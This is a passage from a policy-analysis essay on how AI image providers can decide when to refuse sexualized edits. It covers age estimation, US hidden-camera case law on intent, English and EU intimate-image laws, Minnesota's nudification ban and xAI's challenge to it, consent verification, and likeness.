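Adults who are wrongly refused have a serious objection. Suppose a 26-year-old accountant uploads her own photograph and asks for a glamorous portrait in lingerie. The estimator returns 22, below the service's cutoff, so the service refuses. She is an adult, the picture is of her, and she consents. Yet because of her face, she may not present herself as other women her age do. Some medical conditions make people look young for life, so some of those refused will face this all their lives. Algorithms also underestimate the ages of some groups more than others, so adults in those groups will be refused more often.

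The adult film industry made a version of this argument in *Ashcroft*, and the justices largely accepted it on the question of criminal punishment. A provider can also reduce the harm without lowering the cut-off. It can exclude irrelevant features, such as height or a slight build, from its definition of "looks young", tell the user that the system could not establish adulthood instead of accusing her, and offer human review.

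Checking identification documents seems to offer a fuller answer. American law requires producers of genuine sexually explicit material to examine an identification document for every performer and record the performer's name and date of birth. An image service could do something similar for adults who want to edit pictures of themselves, by matching a document to the face in the upload. In the United States this would meet most of the objection, but the service would have to collect documents such as passports from people who want private pictures.

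In England, proof of her age would not be enough. If the edited picture conveys the impression of a child, the 1978 Act treats it as showing a child, even if her passport proves she is an adult. A service with English users would have to refuse her if its reviewers thought the result gave that impression. It could properly use her documents to correct the age estimator when the estimate was too low and a reviewer finds that she plainly looks adult in the picture.

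Some unfairness remains, and the provider should admit it. The accountant can still hire a photographer for the portrait, but a teenager whom the service wrongly judges to be an adult has no comparable remedy.

### Doubt and contradicted claims

One rule combines the three kinds of age. A provider should refuse a sexualized picture if the person is known to be under 18, if the request gives an age under 18, or if the person does not look clearly adult. Any one of these is enough, even if the other two point to an adult. The provider should therefore refuse to sexualize a 17-year-old actor who plays thirty-year-olds, or the school photograph of the 40-year-old woman, because it shows a child.

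A stated age should therefore count only when it is under 18. If a user says that the person is 16, the service should believe the claim and refuse. A claim that the person is 25 is almost no evidence, because anyone can type a number and the people with most to hide have the strongest reason to give a false one. If the person in the image looks under 18, the service should go by the image. The same applies to a fictional character whose backstory makes her centuries old.

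The grades from non-sexual to explicit apply only when the person is clearly an adult. If the photograph is unclear, the face is hidden or the estimated age is near the cut-off, the model should refuse the sexual edit. Doubt about age favors the defendant in a criminal trial, but it should lead to refusal here because refusing an edit has far less serious consequences than convicting someone.

The provider should fix the cut-off, the algorithm and its version in advance so that decisions are consistent. Two photographs of the same woman may still get different answers. Kalina's estimated age, for example, varied considerably from day to day. But an outsider can rerun the same picture, confirm that the service followed its own rule, and compare the published error rates for different groups.

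Invented adults are easier to handle than real ones because the model chooses how old they look. If a user asks for a woman in an evening gown and gives no age, the model can draw someone who looks about forty. If a check leaves any doubt about whether the person looks adult, the model can discard the picture and draw someone older without any loss to a real adult.

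## Intent: whose purpose makes an image sexual

Exposure, pose and apparent age are all in the picture, even when reviewers disagree about them. Purpose is not, and the phrase "sexual purpose" can refer to several people's aims at once. Take a press photograph of an adult swimmer on the starting block, which a stranger later reposts on a forum for people who find swimsuits arousing. Four things can come apart:

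- The *maker's purpose* was to illustrate a report on the race.
- The *sharer's purpose* is to give the forum sexual material. Someone who asks an image model for a picture is in a similar position, since he wants the picture for something but does not make it by hand.
- The *designed effect* is what the framing, lighting and timing lead people to notice, in this case the start of a race.
- A *viewer's response* is whatever one person happens to feel. One forum member may be aroused, and another may notice only a false start.

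These distinctions are unnecessary for most pictures, because the four match. American courts have had to draw them in hidden-camera cases, where a minor is doing something ordinary and the person filming has a sexual motive.

### One set of videos, two rulings

The last of the six Dost factors is whether an image is "intended or designed to elicit a sexual response in the viewer". "Intended" refers to the maker's state of mind, and "designed" refers to the image. "The viewer" could be an average adult, someone with a sexual interest in children, or the defendant himself.

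The Department of Justice describes a Tenth Circuit case in which the judge told jurors that an image need not be meant to arouse an average viewer, and that they could consider whether it would appeal to people attracted to children. In defending those instructions, the department distinguished the image's designed effect from the viewer's response. It argued that jurors could consider what effect the image would tend to have, but not whether the defendant had in fact responded to it. The distinction is sound but hard to apply in hidden camera cases, where the maker is usually also the only expected viewer.

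The difficulty split the Eighth Circuit in *United States of America v. Matthew McCoy* (2024). McCoy hid a camera by a bathroom, told a fifteen-year-old relative to shower there, and kept two videos of her. A jury convicted him of sexually exploiting a minor, and he received 210 months in prison.

In December 2022 three appeals judges unanimously overturned the convictions. In the opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Matthew McCoy*, they went through the Dost factors and found that only the nudity factor pointed toward lasciviousness. The girl was doing everyday things and did not know about the camera. Prosecutors argued that McCoy's intent made the videos lascivious. The judges replied that the statute depends on whether videos are sexual on their face, not on whether they were meant to appeal to one man's particular interest. They added that the evidence might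 have supported an attempt charge, but the jury had considered only the completed crime.

The full court withdrew that opinion, reheard the case, and upheld the convictions six to five in July 2024. Its reasoning was partly procedural. McCoy had accepted the jury instructions at trial, so he could not easily demand a different legal test on appeal, and the court upholds a verdict if any rational jury could have reached it.

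The majority also kept two statements from earlier Eighth Circuit decisions, that an image must appear sexual on its face and that jurors may consider whether someone intended it to arouse. It thought jurors could infer a sexual purpose from the camera's position, from how McCoy had steered the girl to that room, and from his editing, which left only nude footage. On this view the lascivious exhibition is the work "of the producer or editor of the video", so the child's innocent behavior does not count against a conviction.

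Judge Grasz, writing for the five dissenters, objected that the government had treated the videos as innocent and relied on what McCoy wanted them to be. He called this a "what's-in-the-mind-of-the-defendant" theory and thought it invited jurors to speculate. In his view, a maker's private intention matters when the charge is attempt, but the completed offence requires an image that meets the statutory definition. He also saw a constitutional danger. The Supreme Court has upheld the word "lascivious" against a vagueness challenge because ordinary people understand it, and that reasoning weakens if jurors who believe the maker had a lewd motive can convict over an image that is not lewd.

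The majority quoted a Seventh Circuit decision warning that, without some element of intent, the statute would make a criminal of a doctor who photographs a young patient to make a diagnosis. Grasz replied that the doctor is safe anyway, because the production offence separately requires the purpose of depicting sexually explicit conduct. He is right about production, but the offences of receiving and possessing images have no such requirement. A close clinical photograph can look much like an abusive one, and in that situation purpose may be the main difference between them.

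Judge Kelly, another dissenter, wrote separately that "whose intent matters and how it matters" remained murky and that the Dost factors did not help. She also pointed out that the full court had applied the same law and factors as the panel but reached a different result. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case later that year.

### Other hidden cameras

In *Steen* (2011), the Fifth Circuit had reached a result closer to the dissenters' position. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Boam* (2023) summarizes the case. The defendant had secretly filmed a stranger at a tanning bed who turned out to be sixteen. The Fifth Circuit reversed his conviction because her genitals were not the focal point of the video, and because the evidence suggested that he was excited by spying rather than by what the video showed. His sexual motive for filming did not make the video sexual. In 2016 the same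 court upheld the conviction of a man who had secretly recorded his niece, citing his "documented sexual interest in children". The decisions do not strictly conflict, because the two recordings also differed in what they showed, but motive helped the first defendant and hurt the second.

In *Boam*, a jury convicted a man over hidden camera videos of his fourteen-year-old stepdaughter, and the Ninth Circuit upheld sixteen counts of attempted exploitation and one of possession. On the sixth Dost factor, the court relied on the fact that all the saved videos showed her, although other people regularly used the bathroom. It also relied on his instructions that she shower there and her testimony that he later raped her. Much of this evidence would not be apparent from a single video. In a footnote, the court rejected the reasoning of the original McCoy panel, saying that the maker's intention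 and the character of the image are "not so easily untangled".

The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Charles Hillie* (2022) went furthest in the other direction. The court overturned the convictions of a man who had secretly filmed his girlfriend's daughter during ordinary activities. Its original opinion required an exhibition to connote one of the four sexual acts listed in the statute. In June 2022 the panel relaxed this test, so it is now enough that the minor, or someone or something appearing with her in the image, shows sexual desire or an inclination toward sexual activity.

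Judge Katsas, who was not on the panel but agreed with its result, argued from grammar. The adjective "lascivious" describes the exhibition, and the "visual depiction" of that exhibition is a separate term in the statute. If a girl undresses to take a shower, he reasoned, she does not lasciviously exhibit anything, and a voyeur's motive for filming her cannot change what she did. This is probably the most natural reading of the words, but it leaves a gap in the law. Katsas noted that the federal voyeurism law applies only in a few places under special federal jurisdiction, and that in the District of Columbia voyeurism is a misdemeanor with no heavier penalty when the victim is a child. He raised this gap as an objection to the panel's first, stricter test, but the milder test leaves part of it open. Judge Rao, dissenting from the refusal to rehear the case, would have left the matter to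 the jury and noted that no other circuit read the statute so narrowly.

Later decisions have followed the broader view, but the argument continues. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. William Dahl* (2025), the defendant conceded that the McCoy ruling prevented the court from abandoning the Dost factors. He compared one image to a clinical photograph, but the court rejected the comparison because of the messages surrounding the image. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, Selig (2026) then argued on Dahl's behalf that Congress had tied punishment to "objectively lascivious exhibitions". The Ninth Circuit's *USA v. Hutton* (2025) upheld another hidden camera conviction after a similar concession. Judge Susan Graber agreed with the outcome, but according to the Department of Justice she thought that considering a defendant's state of mind stretches the statutory text, and she suggested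 that Congress clarify it.

The Department of Justice takes a middle position, treating intent as evidence of whether an image is lascivious but not as a substitute for that question. It argues that if "lascivious" means inciting to lust, then evidence that somebody made an image for that purpose helps to show that the word fits. This works well when the intent shows in the material itself, such as in the camera angle or the choice of which footage to keep, because another person can check it. It works badly when the only evidence of motive lies outside the image, since two identical videos could then be judged differently.

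The choice of test matters less for the person who films than for people who receive or possess an image that somebody else made, because recipients and possessors may know nothing of the maker's motive. The person who films can be charged with attempt even if the video falls short of the legal standard, and Boam received thirty years on each of his attempt counts.

### Purpose in intimate image law

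Under laws on intimate images of adults, the maker's purpose is irrelevant. If anyone's purpose matters, it is that of the person who shares the picture. For example, a couple may take a photograph out of affection, and one of them may post it years later out of spite.

Until recently, England and Wales had an offence, dating from 2015, that applied only if a person disclosed a private sexual picture with intent to cause distress. The barrister Mainwaring (2024), in *Sexual Offences in the Online Safety Act 2023*, reports that this condition was considered an important factor in low prosecution rates. A man could say that he was boasting to his friends or thought the picture was funny, and prosecutors had to prove otherwise. The base offence that replaced the 2015 one requires no sexual or malicious purpose. It applies if he intentionally shares the image, the person shown does not consent,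 and he does not reasonably believe she does. A sexual or malicious purpose makes the offence more serious.

| Offence | Purpose or result that prosecutors must prove | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: sharing without consent | None | 6 months |
| England and Wales: sharing to hurt | Intent to cause alarm, distress or humiliation | 2 years |
| England and Wales: sharing for gratification | Sexual gratification of the sharer or someone else | 2 years |
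| US TAKE IT DOWN Act: publishing, adult shown | Intent to cause harm, or actual harm | 2 years |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act: publishing, minor shown | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire | 3 years |

The American provisions treat images of adults and minors differently. For adults, prosecutors can prove psychological, financial or reputational harm instead of intent, as the Congressional Research Service explains. A man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke can therefore still commit the offence if she loses a promotion because of it. For minors, prosecutors need not prove harm or lack of consent, but they must prove a purpose. This is probably because parents post innocent pictures of undressed toddlers, and a rule without any purpose requirement would catch them. Images that violate the specified child exploitation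 laws fall outside these provisions, and prosecutors can use those laws instead.

English law's base offence rests on the idea that the act is wrong whatever the motive. The Third Circuit (2023) stated the general principle in a case about images of children, saying that an obviously wrong intended act is "blameworthy no matter why the actor did it". Separating the act from the motive also suits a usage policy, because a model has much less evidence of motive than a prosecutor does.

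### What a request reveals

In the hidden camera cases, jurors had phone records, testimony and whole collections of files from which to infer a purpose. An image model has little more than the words of the request and the conversation around them. (The EU's AI Act also refers to "intended purpose", but that means the provider's purpose for the system.)

The four purposes also apply differently to an image model. The user decides what the picture should be, so the user's purpose largely replaces the photographer's. The designed effect is often clear from the request, which may specify the pose, framing and clothes. A policy should ignore how a particular viewer will respond, because nobody can know that in advance.

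Suppose three people ask for almost the same picture, a woman of about 35 in a plain navy bikini, standing upright and facing the camera against a gray background. A swimwear shop wants an invented model for its online catalog. A costume designer wants to see an outfit for a cabaret scene on an invented performer. The third user gives the lecturer's name and college, describes her hair and glasses, and writes that he wants to humiliate her in front of her students. He supplies no photograph, so the model can only draw a stranger who fits the description.

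The finished pictures alone would not distinguish the three requests, since they have the same designed effect and none is sexual in its pose or focus. Sexual motive would not distinguish them either, because the cabaret costume may be meant to look seductive, while the man who wants to humiliate the lecturer may have no sexual interest in her. (English law lists humiliation and sexual gratification as separate purposes.) His request differs in its stated aim of harming a real person. The model should draw the first two pictures and refuse the third, which it can do only if the policy lets it consider how a request is worded.

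There is a good case for refusing an image request because of a purpose the user states. Courts use surrounding words in the same way, as the Eighth Circuit did with Dahl's messages. A declared bad purpose is fairly reliable evidence, because people seldom gain anything by inventing one. An auditor with the record can also find the sentence that led to the refusal.

He can leave the sentence out next time, so the rule stops only people who are candid or careless. That would defeat the rule if the wording were the only barrier. But if he uploaded her photograph, the edit would wrong her however politely he asked for it, so the rule against it should not depend on his motive. Without a photograph, a reworded request gets him a picture of a stranger. He could still post it under the lecturer's name, but he could do the same with a picture from the shop's catalog. Letting him have it therefore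 does little harm, and the provider has at least declined to help with a harm that he announced.

The objection that innocent people phrase things badly is more serious. A woman planning a hen party might ask for an invented bride who looks "like a total tart". A shop assistant writing in her third language might ask for a model who will "make men crazy". If particular words trigger a refusal, both women are refused, while someone with worse motives who words his request more carefully gets his image. Users with the same purpose can also get different answers depending on how well they write.

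Part of the remedy is to separate words that describe the picture from words that describe what the user means to do to somebody with it. "Tart" describes the picture, so the model can ignore the tone and grade the request as it would a neutral one for the same clothes and pose. "So that her students laugh at her" describes a harm to an identifiable person, whether or not the wording is crude. Some requests will still be unclear, such as one from a man who wants to "destroy" his brother with a picture for a stag night, and the model can then ask what he means before deciding.

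The model can also tell a user why it refused. The explanation helps innocent and dishonest users alike reword their requests and try again. The provider should tolerate this for pictures that would be acceptable without the stated motive, since secrecy would mostly hurt people who don't know what they did wrong.

A stated good purpose, like a stated adult age, should carry much less weight than a stated bad one. If the cabaret designer asks for a costume more revealing than the service's maximum grade allows, mentioning the cabaret should not raise the limit. A verified business account deserves more weight than a stated purpose because the provider can confirm it and an auditor can look it up. The instruction to "assume good intent", which Virginia alleges was in Grok's system prompt, does little harm when the shop asks for its catalog picture, but it makes no sense once a user has said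 he means to humiliate someone.

The wording of a request also matters for pictures of children, because someone can ask for an ordinary picture in words that express a sexual interest. The judges who disagreed about McCoy had to choose whether a conviction should depend on the image on its face or on the maker's intention. A provider can apply both tests, and should refuse if either the image or the requester's intention is sexual.

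For adults, the English offences suggest a workable order for a provider's decisions. The provider can first refuse an edit because of what it does to a real person, whatever reason the user gives, if any. It can then use any malice the user has declared to decide on further steps, such as a warning or closing the account. A clumsily worded request, like the shop assistant's, should lead to nothing worse than a question.

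## Edits to a real person's picture: change, consent and likeness

When a user uploads a photograph of an adult to be edited, a provider can check whether the result alone shows, say, underwear or a sexual act. It can also compare the result with the original to see whether the edit made the person more exposed or more sexual. English law uses the first test. The EU's ban on AI-made intimate material adds the second, and a Minnesota law, now on hold, depends almost entirely on it.

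### Judging the result, judging the change

The English offences of creating and requesting a purported intimate image, sections 66E and 66F of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, depend on what the finished picture appears to show. A stranger who uses a generative model to show a lecturer in a bra and briefs commits an offence whether she wore a suit or a swimsuit in the original photograph, unless he reasonably believes that she consents.

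The EU's ban, in Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act, also starts with the result, a realistic picture of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity made without explicit consent. Article 5(1b) adds a comparison with the original. A system does not manipulate material under the ban if its edit neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity shown.

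Under Recital 12, the ban does not cover, for example, changing the background of an existing intimate picture, adding a text heading, or improving the contrast or brightness. An edit that uncovers more of a partly nude body is banned, even though the original was already intimate. Try-on tools and medical simulations are lawful if they expose no intimate parts, or if the person shown has explicitly consented. In exceptional cases, doctors may also use such images to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

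The comparison makes sense in a law about products. Without it, software that brightened a nude portrait would count as producing realistic pictures of an identifiable person's intimate parts, and its maker would have to worry about the consent of every sitter. But Recital 12's examples of harmless enhancement are too generous. They include adding a text heading, which can be an insult, and changing the background, which can move a nude woman from her bedroom to her lecture hall. Both edits count as harmless even when they are meant to humiliate her.

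The two laws also apply to different people. Section 66E applies to whoever makes the picture, while the AI Act's ban on use applies to *deployers*, a term that excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The AI Act therefore probably doesn't cover a stranger who edits the lecturer's portrait at home, though national criminal law may. It does cover the company that supplied the tool, if it lacked reasonable safeguards.

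### Twelve edits

Suppose a man has three genuine photographs of the lecturer. One shows her in a suit, another shows her on a beach in a one-piece swimsuit, and the third, which he took when they were a couple, shows her nude except for a towel over her hips. Without her consent, he asks an image model for four edits of each. One brightens the light, one replaces what she is wearing with something that covers as much, one leaves her less covered, and one keeps what she is wearing but changes her pose so that her hips are at the center of the frame.

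| Original | Edit | Result alone: section 66E | Result and change: EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | Brighter light | No | No |
| Suit | Different suit | No | No |
| Suit | Bra and briefs | Yes | Probably not |
| Suit | New pose | Probably not | No |
| One-piece swimsuit | Brighter light | No | No |
| One-piece swimsuit | Different one-piece | No | No |
| One-piece swimsuit | Bikini bottoms only | Yes | Yes |
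| One-piece swimsuit | New pose | Probably not | No |
| Nude with towel | Brighter light | Probably not | No |
| Nude with towel | Different towel | Unclear | No |
| Nude with towel | No towel | Yes | Yes |
| Nude with towel | New pose | Probably | Probably not |

The laws give different results for the bra and briefs because English law treats a body in underwear as exposed. They also seem to differ on the nude photograph. The new pose shows her in an intimate state that no camera recorded, which is enough for section 66E on a natural reading, but Article 5(1b) seems to exempt the edit because it uncovers nothing more than the original did.

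The ban covers systems that generate material as well as systems that manipulate it, but the exemption in Article 5(1b) mentions only manipulation. A regulator could therefore argue that a model that redraws a body in a new position has generated a picture and falls outside the exemption. Recital 14 supports the opposite reading, since it describes the ban as limited to uses that increase nudity or explicitness.

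The English offence may not cover the brightened nude, because it concerns made or altered pictures and a retouched photograph may simply be a photograph. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence, not in force when the Act passed, of secretly keeping an intimate picture that someone sent for limited viewing. For that offence, a "copy" includes one "with modifications" that shows the person in the same intimate state, so Parliament apparently sees a light retouch as a way of copying. Sharing the brightened picture without her consent would be an offence anyway.

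Neither law is likely to cover the clothed lecturer's new poses. English law would apply only if she seemed to be doing something that a reasonable person would consider sexual, and the EU's ban only if the activity were sexually explicit. A provider can close this gap by comparing framing and pose as well as exposure. If its reviewers ask the same questions about both images, they will grade the suit photograph as non-sexual and the edit as suggestive, so the provider can refuse the edit even though the suit hasn't changed.

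Comparing an edited picture with the original gives the least protection to people whose original pictures are already revealing. A woman who once posed nude for a partner, or who sells nude photographs of herself, has not agreed to let strangers rearrange her body. For identifiable people, a provider therefore does better to use both tests, refusing an edit if the result is intimate or if the edit made the picture more sexual. This would also refuse a photographer who only wants better contrast in a nude portrait, but a general image tool can leave that work to ordinary photo software.

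### Pictures that expose nothing

A picture can be sexually abused even when the person in it is fully dressed. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 66AA to the Sexual Offences Act, on sharing a "semen-defaced image", which means a photograph of a person that has, or appears to have, semen on it or in its immediate vicinity. The photograph can be an ordinary passport picture.

Prosecutors must prove the same elements as in the base offence of sharing an intimate image. A defendant has a defence if he can prove a reasonable excuse. He is also exempt if he reasonably believes the defaced image was already public with the consent of the person pictured. The offence covers computer-altered pictures that appear to be photographs, including an AI edit that adds the stain.

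It does not cover making the image and keeping it, and it exempts the provider of an internet service that somebody else uses to share it. The section still had no commencement date in July 2026.

The wording of section 66AA is close to what a model specification needs, because a checker can see whether the mark is there without deciding whether the picture is sexual. But it covers only one form of degradation, and people will think of others. A provider can go a little further and refuse to add sexual fluids, sexual objects or sexual captions to a picture of an identifiable person. Refusing sexual captions would also deal with the text headings that the EU's recital allows.

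### Minnesota's law

Minnesota's legislature passed the first US state ban on nudification tools with one dissenting vote. The law took effect on 1 August 2026. According to Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, nobody who owns or controls a website, app or other service may let a user "nudify" a picture, or do it for the user. Advertising such a service is also illegal. An image is nudified if it meets two conditions:

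- Somebody has altered or generated it to depict an *intimate part* that is "not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable individual.
- It is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that individual.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person shown can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. A service is exempt if using it to nudify an image takes "technical skill", which the law defines as substantial skill and judgment by a human creator. Conventional photo-editing software can therefore stay on sale.

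Minnesota's provision is broader than the UK's offence of making or supplying a generator of purported intimate images, because it applies regardless of the tool's purpose. A general image tool with a weak filter might well fall outside the UK offence.

The list of body parts comes from the state's criminal code. The *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Legislature, 2025) say that intimate parts include "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". The definition doesn't require bare skin. It belongs to sexual assault law, which needs to protect covered and bare parts equally because a man can grope a woman through her clothes.

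The missing requirement leaves the word "depict" unclear. The sensible reading is that a picture depicts a body part when it shows some of the part's skin, or perhaps a close-fitting garment over it. If a picture instead depicted a breast whenever the shape was there under clothing, the lecturer's suit photograph would already depict her breasts, and an edit putting her in a bikini would not newly depict them. On that reading, a user who extended a head-and-shoulders portrait into a full-length figure in a suit would also literally have nudified it, since the original showed no buttocks, and that can't be what the legislature meant.

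The state reads its law in roughly this way. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office compared a competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo with a fully clothed man whom software redraws in one, and wrote that the ban covers only the second picture. The same reasoning applies to the string bikini that the stranger put on the lecturer, so Minnesota's law is the only one considered so far that plainly seems to forbid the typical Grok request.

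It would not forbid any of the three new poses in the table, as long as they show no new part of her body. It also has no exception for consent, so it prohibits the edit even when a shopper uploads her own photograph in jeans to see how a swimsuit would look on her. The EU's recital, by contrast, lists try-on tools as lawful.

### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Fortune (2026) reported the company's complaint that the definition of "intimate part" covers body parts people routinely show in public. According to TechSpot, xAI gave shirtless men and harmless swimwear pictures as examples, and calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 such images would owe $50 billion.

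The legal dispute begins with whether the law regulates speech or conduct. American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. Minnesota replied that its law regulates conduct, because it targets a feature of a tool, and that any speech involved belongs to the users, not xAI. This argument is clever but not wholly convincing, because nobody can tell whether a service broke the law without looking at what its pictures show. The state's fallback argument is that a rule can require some examination of content and still be neutral about ideas. Minnesota also argued that xAI was challenging the whole law before anybody had enforced it, so xAI had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

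On particular kinds of picture, the state's answers are uneven:

- *Swimwear.* The harm, it argued, lies in showing intimate parts that people "did not themselves choose to present to the world" in that image. This is a good account of the lecturer's complaint. It does not explain why the law stops the shopper, who did choose.
- *Satire.* xAI's example was a male politician as a shirtless strongman. Minnesota answered that satire isn't realistic enough to count, and that anyone could make the picture with conventional software instead. Some satire is realistic, though, and the other answer makes the lawfulness of a picture depend on how hard it was to produce.
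- *Consent.* An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, the state argued. But a woman deciding on breast reconstruction after cancer surgery can't photograph a result that doesn't exist yet.

xAI also objected that the law has no mental element, so that a provider which forbids nudification and enforces its rules can still be liable. The EU's ban spares a general-purpose provider with reasonable and adequate safeguards. Minnesota pointed to xAI's own figure of 70,000 reports in 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as evidence that existing laws had not solved the problem.

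The parties also disagreed about when the harm occurs. xAI distinguished making a picture from spreading it, and proposed relying on laws against distribution, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state argued that the injury happens when the software makes the picture. Its lawyers cited the testimony of three women whose friend had made sexual images of them and of dozens of others. One missed two months of work, and another still looks around restaurants wondering who has seen hers. Much of that distress is about who might have the pictures, so it supports both sides to some degree. It also shows that a victim rarely knows whether a picture has spread, which is a practical reason to act before anyone makes it.

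Judge Donovan Frank, of the federal trial court in Minnesota, refused three times to block the law:

- On 31 July he denied emergency relief. In U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he was ruling on a motion that xAI had filed nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and he took the delay to suggest that the harm was not immediate.
- On 4 September he denied a preliminary injunction. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".
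- Soon afterwards he declined to suspend the law during an appeal, as Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, reported.

None of this settled the free speech question. In his September ruling, Frank mentioned the financial and psychological harm to the people shown (MPR News, 2026), but he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Constantin's (2026) *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* reports that the US Department of Justice had by then filed in support of the company.

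On 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction that put the law on hold while the lawsuit proceeds, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Courts normally weigh the chance of success before granting such an order, so the judges probably saw some merit in xAI's case, but the order does not show which argument persuaded them.

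The case has already shown that a provider can apply a stricter rule in one state. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reported that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling. The state's lawyers emphasized xAI's statement that it could switch off the image-editing feature selectively.

A company isn't bound by the First Amendment, so it can adopt Minnesota's comparison whatever happens to the law. The phrase "original unaltered image" is worth copying because it means a checker should compare the final result with the photograph the user first uploaded, rather than with the latest version in an editing session.

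### What a provider can know about consent

The laws differ on what consent must cover. Under the amendments in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, either consent to the particular act or general consent that covers it would count for the English offences of taking, copying and sharing. The EU requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A swimwear model who signs a release allowing "any edits" may have consented to a nude version under the English test, if the release extends that far, but is unlikely to have done so under the EU's.

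English law also asks whether a defendant's belief in consent was reasonable, considering any steps he took to find out. A court can hear evidence of those steps, but an image model usually has only a photograph and the user's claim of consent, which is as easy to type when it is false. Minnesota's lawyers cited material from RAINN, an American organization against sexual violence, in which fewer than half of the nudification apps studied asked whether the person pictured had consented.

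A tick box is therefore poor evidence that the person pictured has consented, but a user's statement that the person has not consented is good evidence, for the same reason that a stated age counts only when it is under 18. When Reuters' testers told Grok that the man in the photograph objected, that was enough reason to refuse.

Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation demands more of systems intended to make intimate material. They should have means for "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent" that comply with data protection law. The recital doesn't describe any. Three seem feasible:

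- A user who wants to edit her own picture takes a live photograph, and the service matches it to the face in the upload.
- If the picture shows somebody else, the service contacts that person, shows her the requested edit, and proceeds only if she agrees and passes the same check.
- A business deposits signed releases from its models, and the service ties each release to particular photographs and kinds of edit.

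Each of these is incomplete. A face match establishes who is holding the phone but not whether she is acting freely, since an abusive partner may be standing next to her. Her consent to making a picture doesn't cover publishing it later. The records also create a risk, because a blackmailer could exploit a database that links verified faces to intimate pictures. A provider can limit that risk by keeping only proof that the check took place, though an auditor will then have less to examine.

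As with age, wrongly refusing an edit does far less harm than wrongly approving one. A general-purpose tool without a consent check should therefore refuse every edit that sexualizes an identifiable adult, even edits the person would have welcomed.

The refusal burdens the shopper and the cancer patient more than Minnesota's lawyers acknowledged. A live face match is a reasonable compromise for them, at least for swimwear and medical previews, where the benefit is clear and the picture is mild or has an obvious use. A couple who want explicit pictures of each other would have to use a service built for collecting consent or take the pictures themselves.

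### Likeness and invented adults

All these rules require a real person. The EU's recital excludes material that doesn't depict identifiable people, and Minnesota's definition and the English offences also require an individual. This limit follows from the rules' purpose, since an invented person has no privacy to lose and can't be asked for consent. Changing the swimwear company's invented model from a suit into a bikini therefore wrongs no one. For clearly adult invented people, the provider needs only its graded scale.

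A provider still has to decide which pictures are of invented people. Users may say that the woman in an upload is computer-generated, which is as easy to claim as consent. The provider can treat every realistic upload as a photograph of a real person unless it can confirm from its own records that its model produced the face from a description that named nobody.

Requests without an upload are harder to judge because there may be no original to compare with the result. A model can often draw a famous actress from her name alone. Minnesota's wording refers to "an original", and a court could accept any clothed photograph of her as that original. A model specification can more simply treat a named or clearly described real person as if the user had uploaded a picture of them in everyday dress. The same rule should cover a television character drawn with the actor's face, because the image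 still shows a real person's likeness.

Under Minnesota law, a person can also be identifiable from "personal information displayed in connection with the image". A picture that resembles nobody in particular can therefore still identify the lecturer if the lecturer's name and college are printed beneath it. The provider can refuse a request for that caption, but if the user adds it after downloading the picture, only the platform where he posts it can respond.

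Accidental resemblance is different, because a model that draws millions of faces will sometimes draw one that looks like a real person, and neither the user nor the provider has done anything wrong. Checking every output against ordinary people's faces would require the provider to build a database of them, which would be more intrusive than the resemblance. It is better to judge likeness by whether the request and the upload point to a real person, check the output only against well-known faces, and remove a picture if someone complains that it recognizably shows them. An outsider with the request log can verify that first judgment without face recognition.

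The EU's ban, section 66E and Minnesota's law are still limited to realistic images. A nude of the lecturer that is obviously a drawing escapes all three, because nobody would take it for a photograph. Legislators have good reason to protect drawing, which includes most political caricature. But much of the lecturer's complaint still applies to a drawing, because her students would recognize her, it sexualizes her, and she did not agree to it. A provider can apply its rule to recognizable real people in any style and still allow drawings of a senator as a balloon or a pig, since political mockery seldom requires showing the person undressed.

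## Published model policies and a written decision rule

Providers have already had to answer these questions in writing. Their rules on sexual content are mostly short, and none of the documents compared here defines "sexualized".

Four of the documents govern what people may do with a model: OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI. Meta's rules cover what people post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, whatever tool made the picture. Three of Meta's policies matter for borderline edits: *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, *Adult Sexual Exploitation* and *Bullying and Harassment*.

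OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. The first draft, released in May 2024, had a flat rule against responding with "NSFW" (not safe for work) content. In February 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content and called the change a move away from "AI paternalism".

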